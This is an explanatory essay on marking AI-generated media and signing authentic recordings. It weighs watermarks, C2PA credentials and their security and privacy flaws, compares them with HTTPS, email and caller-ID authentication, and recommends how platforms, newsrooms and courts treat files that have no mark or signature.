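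Few real recordings currently have signatures, so a missing signature is weak evidence that a recording is fake, unless its supposed source nearly always signs. Suppose a news agency signs its pictures and 95% of them still have a readable signature when they reach viewers. If 10% of the pictures circulating under its name are AI-made and none of those are signed, an unsigned picture has a 69% chance of being AI-made. The agency could reasonably cite the missing signature when disowning a fake.

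A politician might use that argument to dismiss a leaked video, perhaps by pointing out that the party signs all its official footage. But the party didn't record the leak, and whoever did, perhaps a waiter with an old phone, may never sign anything.

Unsigned pictures are also easier to discredit by changing their dates. Most cameras record a date in ordinary metadata that anyone can edit, so someone could make a photograph of today's attack look several years old. Young and colleagues propose that public checking tools ignore unsigned metadata. This would keep false dates from misleading people, but the tools would also ignore the correct dates on honest photographers' unsigned pictures.

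### Which results to show the public

Young and colleagues also worked out which results a checker could rely on despite these attacks. They assumed good conditions, in which a secure online service makes and signs the content and links its manifest, watermark and fingerprint to one another. Only 20 of the 60 possible combinations of results gave high confidence. In all 20, either the file had an intact manifest that matched its content, or a watermark led to a stored manifest that matched. They suggest showing only these results in public tools and giving investigators access to the rest.

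This policy would block many reversal attacks, but it would also hide useful evidence. A screenshot does not match the hash in the stored manifest, so a watermark that survives in it gives only low confidence. A public tool that followed the policy would have shown no result for screenshots of the McConnell picture, although Snopes could still have got a result through special access.

Google has opened its detector to everyone. That helps ordinary users, but Young and colleagues warn that attackers can use a public detector to learn how to defeat the watermark. They recommend that companies add safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or separate keys, before opening their detectors.

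### Casual users, organized fraud and states

People who share fakes as jokes or to get attention will usually choose the easiest method. If a popular app adds a robust watermark by default, many of them will leave it in, and some won't know it is there.

Fraudsters have more reason to remove marks, because they can reuse one removal tool on fakes for many victims. Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, told 404 Media that visible watermarks weren't enough to stop persistent people from tricking others with Sora videos. Scams that arrive by private message or phone call also avoid the labels a social media platform might show.

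Young and colleagues expect states and other advanced attackers to be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, even where companies use the best available versions. But governments don't always try to. The White House posted a fake picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears that contained Google's watermark, as Google confirmed to The Intercept (2026). Gemini later gave inconsistent results for the same picture, so the public didn't get a clear answer despite the watermark.

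Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, says in The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* that deceiving the public would become "significantly harder" if the whole industry adopted Microsoft's approach, although states and skilled individuals could still do it. Young and colleagues are more cautious about the effect on actual harm. Their internal analysis covered 14 kinds of risk, including fraud, harassment and disinformation, and for some of them they predicted little benefit from any of the three methods.

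### How often fakes carry a mark

Farid's argument depends on how many deceivers leave marks in their fakes, and nobody has a good count. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) offers some evidence from images posted on X. OpenAI's checking tool found a SynthID watermark in 36 of the AI-generated images and in none of the real ones. Most of the AI images had no watermark, partly because OpenAI was still introducing it when people posted them. No C2PA manifests survived, because X removes metadata from uploads. But the sample was of AI images in general, and deceivers may leave marks in place less often.

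Published fact-checks can make watermarked fakes look more common than they are, because a watermark makes a fake much easier to expose. Fact-checkers found SynthID in the McConnell picture, the Eiffel Tower protest and the elderly French couple, among others. These cases show that watermarks help catch some deceivers, but not how many. Suppose that 30% of fakes carry a watermark, and that fact-checkers can expose 90% of those but only 30% of the rest. Then 56% of the fakes they expose will carry a watermark, nearly twice the true share.

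eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) called that case an unusual real-world demonstration, which suggests that such successes were still uncommon in July. The picture had also already gone viral when Snopes checked it. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that marking systems help fact-checkers, but that members of the public neither widely understand nor use them. For now, marks probably do more to help experts correct a false story than to stop people believing it in the first place.

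Even so, catching careless deceivers could make a real difference, as the earlier example with 20 deceptive items showed. Researchers could collect fakes that fact-checkers had exposed by other means, such as finding the original photograph, and test each one for every known mark. This would show whether checkers could find marks in only one deceptive item in 20 or in half of them.

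## Marking synthetic output or signing authentic media: the case for each

Marking AI output works best against deceivers who are too careless to remove the mark. Signing real recordings doesn't depend on what deceivers do, but it requires more work from the people who film and photograph real events. Most companies and campaigners support a mix of the two, but they disagree about which deserves more effort and what viewers should conclude from a file with neither a mark nor a signature.

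### The two approaches side by side

An AI watermark has to be hard to remove, whereas a signature has to be hard to forge. Susser and colleagues call the two functionally opposite because a watermark should survive when somebody alters the file, while a signature should break. A picture that loses either one looks like an ordinary picture. This hides a fake that had a watermark, but it does little harm to a real picture that had a signature, as long as people trust ordinary pictures.

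A company that refuses to take part does much more damage to marking than to signing. Suppose 19 of 20 generators mark everything, and the twentieth makes 2% of all AI pictures. Then 98% of AI pictures would be marked, but possibly almost none of the deceptive ones, because everyone who wants to deceive can use the twentieth generator. If a camera maker refuses to sign, its customers can't prove where their pictures came from, but other people's signatures are as reliable as before. A company does more damage to signing by signing pictures it shouldn't, as Nikon did when its Z6III signed a picture of a pug flying a plane.

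| | Marking AI output | Signing real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | Companies that run generators, and platforms that read the marks | Makers of phones, cameras and editing software, publishers, and platforms |
| Cost of one defector | Anyone can use it to make unmarked fakes | Small if it doesn't sign, large if it signs fakes |
| Most common failure | A fake has no mark | A real recording has no signature |
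| Who bears the burden | People who use AI honestly | People who record real events |
| Privacy risk | The mark may identify an account | The record may identify a device, place or person |
| What is left over | Real files and unmarked fakes | Unsigned real files and nearly all fakes |

### The case for marking

A few large companies can mark a great deal of synthetic content without anyone else doing anything. Gowal and colleagues describe a system that watermarks every image Google's AI makes, whether or not the user knows. When OpenAI adopted the same watermark, its new images carried it immediately. Signing authentic photos takes longer to spread because camera makers have to wait for people to buy new cameras.

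Marking synthetic output also requires nothing of witnesses. Someone who films a police beating on a ten-year-old phone doesn't need new equipment, an account or any knowledge of the standard. If marking fails, that person's video is no less credible than it was before.

Marking is especially useful against people who post fakes in bulk. Germani and Spitale oppose "AI-generated" labels on individual works, but they think watermarks suit bot networks, spam and other automated content. A watermark that is unreliable for judging one picture can still expose an account that posts many. If an account posts 20 AI pictures and the platform has an independent 50% chance of finding a mark in each, the chance of missing all 20 is about one in a million. But if the account's owner uses a generator that doesn't mark its output, the platform will miss all 20.

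### The case for signing

Marking requires cooperation from companies whose customers may not want it, but signing relies mostly on people who want to be believed. In Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*, Jessica Young, co-chair of the study, lists publishers, public figures, governments and businesses among those with good reason to certify what they share. They may still need a push, as the tipping-point example showed, but signing doesn't go against their interests.

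Forging a signature is usually harder than removing a mark. A deceiver can remove a metadata manifest by taking a screenshot, but forging a camera's signature requires stealing a key, finding a security flaw or tricking the camera into photographing a fake.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expects platforms to get worse at identifying AI content as AI gets better at imitating reality. He therefore thinks it will be "more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Head Calls Out Camera Companies for Going in the Wrong Direction* (2026). He means that cameras would cryptographically sign pictures when they take them.

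This would suit Instagram's owner, Meta. As Engadget's *Instagram chief* points out, the work would fall to camera makers, while Meta has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and admits that it can't reliably detect AI content on its platform. Mosseri's argument is also stronger against some detection methods than others. More realistic pictures will defeat software that looks for AI's mistakes, but greater realism doesn't remove a watermark that the generator added for detectors to find. LinkedIn also labeled nearly five times the share of Indicator's test posts that Instagram did, so better AI can't be the main reason for Instagram's low rate.

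Young and colleagues say that a priority "must be certifying reality itself". They expect attention to shift back from identifying AI content to validating what is real. But they still want synthetic media marked, and recommend that AI companies attach a manifest to it and add a watermark that can be used to recover the manifest.

Microsoft has several interests here, since it helped found C2PA, offers AI image generators and sells cloud computing. Its study found that provenance is most secure when a cloud service makes and signs the content. The technical reason is sound, because the owner of a personal computer can usually alter any program on it, including the one that signs. Still, the finding favours companies that run large data centres over makers of simple cameras. Broadcasters would also benefit if audiences could recognise their footage, and a report from their European Broadcasting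 Union, EBU (2025), describes C2PA as becoming a cornerstone of verifiable provenance.

### Whether the signatures are ready

Signatures are hard to forge only if the software that checks them works properly. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) conclude that C2PA doesn't yet meet its own security goals and that nobody should rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They found that an attacker could replace the trusted timestamp on a signed picture without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. C2PA also still makes revocation checks optional. Months after Nikon revoked the certificate for its falsely signed pictures, one approved checking tool reported such a picture's signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

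Signatures can also expire. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a signature could expire while the record must still be kept. Once its signature expires, a real picture is in the same position as an unsigned one, perhaps just when someone needs to prove it is real.

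These critics call C2PA a promising idea and suggest repairs, including mandatory revocation checks, timestamps bound to the content and independent audits of approved products. Google's Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. One of the critics, Neal Krawetz, has developed a rival signature format called SEAL and so has a reason to stress C2PA's faults, but other people can check the demonstrations for themselves.

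### People whom signing leaves out

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, takes part in C2PA and has pressed it to consider people at risk. Its *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide* (2025) argues that a large share of online content will never have traceable provenance, because some people will use open-source tools that don't support it and a huge amount of media is older than the technology. WITNESS fears that audiences will trust one journalist's picture and doubt another's because only one of them had the right tools, and that courts will dismiss evidence of abuses for lack of cryptographic metadata.

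One reply is to make secure signing cheap and widespread. Young and colleagues want signing devices to be widely accessible, including where the internet is unreliable. This would help future witnesses, but new features take years to reach the cheapest phones, and old footage will never have a signature from the moment of capture.

Somebody else can also sign a video on a witness's behalf. A news agency could receive an unsigned video, check the location and weather, interview the person who filmed it, and publish it with its own signature. The signature would show that the agency vouches for the video, not that a secure camera recorded it. Viewers would have to trust the agency, but many already do. The main weakness is that a witness still has to find an organisation willing to do this work, and agencies have time for only a small share of the videos people send them.

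WITNESS says nobody should automatically discredit content without provenance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes a manifest as evidence "when present and silent when absent". This is good advice today because few real pictures have signatures. It will be harder to follow if signing becomes common, because people may then judge a witness with an old phone by the worldwide average signing rate, as in the earlier war-zone example.

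### People whom signing exposes

A witness who can sign footage may be safer leaving it unsigned. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* illustrates this danger with invented scenarios. In one, quoted in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), a documentary filmmaker's editing software asked for her name, email address and country during installation, and by default it attaches them to every file she exports. She sends a press freedom group a clip of managers confronting workers, believing the submission is anonymous, but the file contains her name.

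C2PA's principles are meant to prevent this. According to WITNESS's *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*, the C2PA specifications must not require anyone's identity and must let people remove sensitive information before sharing a file. But these principles apply to the standard, not to every product or law that uses it. WITNESS warns that a government could make journalists register their identities before their work can carry valid credentials, without changing the standard. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes pressure from creators too, some of whom want their identity in the record to assert their rights. The default setting therefore matters a great deal, because the people most at risk may never change it.

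Even with the Pixel 10's single-use keys, someone may be able to connect an anonymous photo to one posted under a real name. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, reviews tests by Golaszewski's team in which pictures with separate certificates could still be linked to the same device through consistent metadata, such as the versions of editing tools and the order of edits.

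Checking a file can also reveal information about the person who checks it. A website that verifies uploads receives the file, its metadata, the user's internet address and the time of the check. Some software that runs on the user's device has also contacted a server every minute during a session, which could reveal when an investigator was examining a file and for how long.

Better cryptography can solve part of this problem. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026), by a co-author of Microsoft's study, describes methods that range from pseudonyms to full anonymity. One use would let a news agency confirm that an affiliated photographer took a picture without learning which one, so no government could force the agency to reveal the name. These methods can't hide other clues to the photographer's identity, such as a face reflected in a window or the fact that only three people were in the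 room.

Privacy can also conflict with security. The Pixel 10 Pro leaves a photo's GPS location outside the signed part of the file so that the owner can delete it without breaking the signature. Because the location is unsigned, Golaszewski and colleagues were able to insert a false one, which an approved checking tool displayed without warning. They propose adding further signatures when someone removes details, which would let the owner hide a location while preventing others from adding a false one.

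WITNESS still supports provenance technology. At the launch of its report, described in WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, Jacobo Castellanos called the technology "a key tool for reclaiming trust" that needs safeguards against surveillance. WITNESS wants records to focus on how someone made a file, not who made it. This seems right as a default, because a viewer who wants to know whether AI made a picture rarely needs the photographer's name, and a photographer who wants credit can choose to add it.

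### People whom marking burdens

Marks stay in the work of people who have no reason to remove them. In the earlier example with 95% coverage of ordinary AI items, checkers found marks in 361 ordinary items and one deceptive item. If viewers treated the mark as a sign of deception, they would be wrong about 361 of the 362 marked items.

Germani and Spitale argue that AI labels stigmatise legitimate work. In their example, an artist generates a first sketch and then paints over it by hand. If the watermark survives, a platform may label the finished work "AI-generated" and ignore the painting, and if it doesn't, a detector may treat the work as entirely human. On Techdirt, Mike Masnick similarly complains that a yes-or-no text watermark groups cheats with people who have good reasons to use AI, including people writing in a second language and some disabled people.

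Much of this burden comes from how people use the mark, not from the mark itself. A platform can use watermarks to find spam without labeling every picture that has one, and it can label a picture "background extended with AI" instead of "AI-generated" if the manifest records the edit. Germani and Spitale propose replacing AI labels with explanations of the creative process and improving public education about information. An explanation would help an honest newsroom or artist, but a deceiver could write a false one, so explanations can't replace marks where deception is the main concern.

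Marks can also reduce privacy. *PP-Mark* (2026) proposes a watermark that people can verify without the AI company's own service. The paper acknowledges that stronger verification could make generated media easier to trace, which may be undesirable for anonymous or sensitive expression. A dissident who makes satirical AI images could face some of the same dangers as a witness with a signed video. A similar solution is to have the mark identify the generator but not the account.

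Signing imposes the more serious burden. A signed record could put a witness in prison, while an illustrator may lose some readers over an unfair AI label. But far more people use AI for ordinary work than film atrocities, so the burden of marking falls on many more people. Both burdens are reasons to be careful about what a mark or signature reveals.

### How the web made a missing credential suspicious

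Young and colleagues expect people to become suspicious of media that lacks a credential. Websites, email and phone calls have already gone through parts of this change.

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. For years, browsers showed a padlock on sites that used it and no warning on most sites that didn't. Google's Chrome browser reversed this in stages (The Hacker News, 2018). In January 2017 it began showing "Not secure" on unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. It extended the warning that October to unencrypted pages where people typed any text, and on 24 July 2018 to all unencrypted pages.

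By then, most browsing was already encrypted. Google (2018) reported in February that HTTPS protected more than 68% of Chrome traffic on Android and Windows and more than 78% on Macs and Chromebooks. But popular sites had adopted HTTPS much faster than small ones. DigiCert, which sells the certificates that HTTPS needs, found that only 43% of the top million sites used it by default, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Millions of websites using HTTP may be labelled “Not Secure”*.

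Phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, also adopted HTTPS quickly. Under 3% used it in the third quarter of 2016. A year later almost 25% did, as APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017* shows, and by the third quarter of 2018 the share was 49%, Krebs on Security (2018) reported. Some of the rise came from the general spread of HTTPS. The first Chrome warnings probably contributed too, since they appeared on the kind of page a phishing site needs.

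We can estimate how much a missing padlock told a user by then. Let $a$ be the share of honest items with a valid credential and $b$ the share of deceptive ones. A missing credential multiplies the odds of deception by

$$\frac{1-b}{1-a}.$$

With 49% of phishing sites and 43% of the top million sites on HTTPS, the factor is $0.51/0.57$, or about 0.9, so an unencrypted site was slightly less likely to be a phishing site than an encrypted one. Using Chrome's traffic figures for $a$ instead gives a factor between 1.6 and 2.3. The comparison is rough because one set of figures covers sites and the other covers browsing, but even the higher result is weak evidence.

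The "Not secure" label was still a useful warning about the connection, which is what HTTPS protects. People were wrong to treat the padlock as a sign that a site's owner was honest. A certificate proved only that its holder controlled the web address, and a criminal can control a web address as easily as anyone else.

### Email and telephone calls

Email has a similar history. Receiving services can check whether a domain's owner authorised the computer that sent a message, or whether the message carries the domain's signature. Google reported in 2013 that about 91% of the legitimate mail reaching Gmail came from authenticated senders. Gmail didn't begin showing a question mark in place of the sender's picture on messages it couldn't authenticate until 2016. In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail.

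Spammers adopted email authentication early. In 2004, when the SPF authentication standard was about a year old, the filtering company MX Logic found that 16% of the spam in one sample came from domains with SPF records. A spammer could register a domain and authenticate its mail. Authentication was valuable because it made a particular bank harder to impersonate, but it didn't show that an unfamiliar sender was honest.

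Caller ID signing has had more trouble. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the phone company that puts a call onto the network signs the caller's number. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains that the company also grades the call A, B or C, depending on how much it claims to know about the customer and their right to use the number. The system works only on internet-based phone networks, so the signature is lost when a call passes through older equipment.

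Large US carriers had to start signing calls in 2021. Five years later, only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), and that was a record. TNS (2025) found that 84% of calls between the largest carriers had verified signatures, compared with only 21% in another part of the network. It blames smaller carriers with older equipment for the difference. Both companies sell services that help carriers fight robocalls, so they benefit when carriers worry about these gaps.

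Robocallers can easily get good grades. Among the ten companies whose signed calls included the highest share of robocalls, 71% of signed calls had an A, the top grade. Across the network, robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls, 1.6% of those with an A and 7.8% of those with a C, the lowest grade. An A therefore only halves the chance that a call is a robocall, and a signed call with a C is more likely than the average call to be one. In May 2026, the US regulator proposed setting stricter standards for the grades and cutting off companies that enable illegal calls.

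| | Adoption when a missing credential began to count | How quickly bad actors obtained credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 68–78% of Chrome traffic, but 43% of the top million sites | From under 3% of phishing sites to 49% in two years |
| Email | About 91% of legitimate Gmail messages, three years before the question mark | 16% of one spam sample within about a year |
| Phone calls | No general warning yet, with 54.8% of calls signed | By 2026, A grades on 71% of calls signed by the ten worst companies |

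Photo signing is far from the level of adoption at which browsers and email services changed their defaults. If about 0.5% of real pictures have a readable signature, as estimated earlier, and no fakes do, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 1.005. If 70% of real pictures were signed, the factor would be 3.3, but it would fall to 1.7 if 49% of fakes also had valid signatures.

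Fakes might acquire signatures more slowly than phishing sites did. Anyone with a domain can get a website certificate, while signing a fake photograph takes a compromised camera or a convincing picture of a screen. But a deceiver needs only one such camera to sign thousands of fakes. Old photographs are also a problem, because nobody can go back and sign a 2015 photograph at the moment of capture, whereas the owner of an old website can add HTTPS in an afternoon.

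Chrome's staged approach would work better for pictures than changing everything at once. Chrome began with passwords and card numbers, where the harm was greatest and site owners had the most reason to act. A similar rollout for signing might begin with official government statements or a news agency's own pictures, because those sources can sign routinely. A missing signature could then count against a file attributed to one of them without counting against a stranger's phone video.

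### What to show when there is no mark or signature

A platform or checking tool can show no notice on an unlabeled file, show one such as "origin unknown", run an AI detector, or ask for more proof when the stakes are high.

Young and colleagues favour saying little for now. They would show the public only high-confidence results, so a notice would normally depend on a valid manifest, and tools would clearly separate any weaker results they showed. They add that as provenance becomes more common, it may make sense for tools to start reporting when it "cannot be asserted", but they don't specify the level of adoption at which this should happen. Experience with the earlier systems suggests that adoption should be well above half, and that a high average isn't enough if whole groups of honest users are still far below it.

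The drawback of this cautious approach is that viewers can take a missing label as reassurance when other posts have labels, as the experiments on AI labels found. But a notice on every file of unknown origin would be worse at present. If AI made 40% of pictures, platforms recognised half of those, and hardly any real pictures had signatures, about 80% of posts would be marked "origin unknown". People would soon ignore the notice, or it would make them doubt real photographs, as the word "incomplete" did in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

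If a platform received 60 million new real pictures a day and ran a detector with a 1% false-positive rate on everything, it would wrongly label about 600,000 real pictures as synthetic each day. Young and colleagues treat detectors as a last resort for files that have no provenance. They would give only trusted partners access to the detector and hide its scores even from them, because attackers can use the scores to learn how to fool it.

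Asking for more proof makes sense when the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost. If a file has a probability $p$ of being fake, the check catches a share $s$ of fakes, acting on a fake causes harm $L$, and the check costs $c$, including any delay to real files, then it is worth asking when

$$p\,s\,L>c.$$

The missing mark or signature affects only $p$. The decision often depends more on $L$, which can differ greatly between a holiday photo and a video that might start a riot.

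Social media platforms should normally say nothing on the post itself, but let people tap for details such as "We found no record of this picture's origin. Most real photographs don't have one either." They should also explain beside every AI label that they miss some AI content. Detectors can send suspicious posts to human reviewers once those posts spread widely or start earning money, since $L$ grows with the audience.

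Platforms first need to display the evidence they already receive. Young and colleagues posted an AI picture with Content Credentials on several platforms in February 2026. LinkedIn displayed the credentials automatically, while the labels in the researchers' examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube appeared after the user had declared that the content was AI-generated. A platform should not tell users that a file's origin is unknown until it can reliably read the marks and signatures it receives.

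Newsroom editors should treat every unsigned file from outside as having an unknown origin, but not as suspect. They can ask the source for the original file and for pictures taken just before and after it, then compare the scene with maps and other footage. Suppose that 5% of the videos sent to a news desk are fake, that checking catches 80% of the fakes and takes two hours of work and delay, and that publishing a fake does as much damage as losing 200 hours. Each two-hour check then prevents an expected loss of eight hours, so the desk should check every video. If it can't, it should start with those that would do the most harm if they were fake.

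Journalists can also use evidence that would mislead the public. Young and colleagues note that journalists and civil society groups can use uncertain results, such as a possible fingerprint match, as part of a wider analysis. The newsroom can then sign the video when it publishes it and state what it checked, while leaving out anything that would identify the witness.

In court, judges have more time than editors, and both sides can question witnesses and experts. US federal courts already require the party offering a recording to produce enough evidence that it is what they claim, and testimony from someone who saw the events can be enough. A missing signature alone shouldn't change this. Excluding every unsigned video would most harm people with old phones and those who had removed identifying details for safety.

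A missing signature could matter if a party claims in court that a file is the untouched original from a phone that signs by default. If 95% of such originals have a valid signature and fakes never do, a missing signature multiplies the odds that the file is fake by 20. The court would then need an explanation, which could be innocent, such as a messaging app having stripped the metadata. If the phone can't sign, the factor is 1, so a missing signature isn't evidence either way.

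Courts should also be careful with valid signatures, because Golaszewski and colleagues found flaws in timestamps, locations and revocation checks. Signatures can expire before a trial begins, so investigators should verify a signed file as soon as they collect it, using more than one tool, and keep a dated record of the results.
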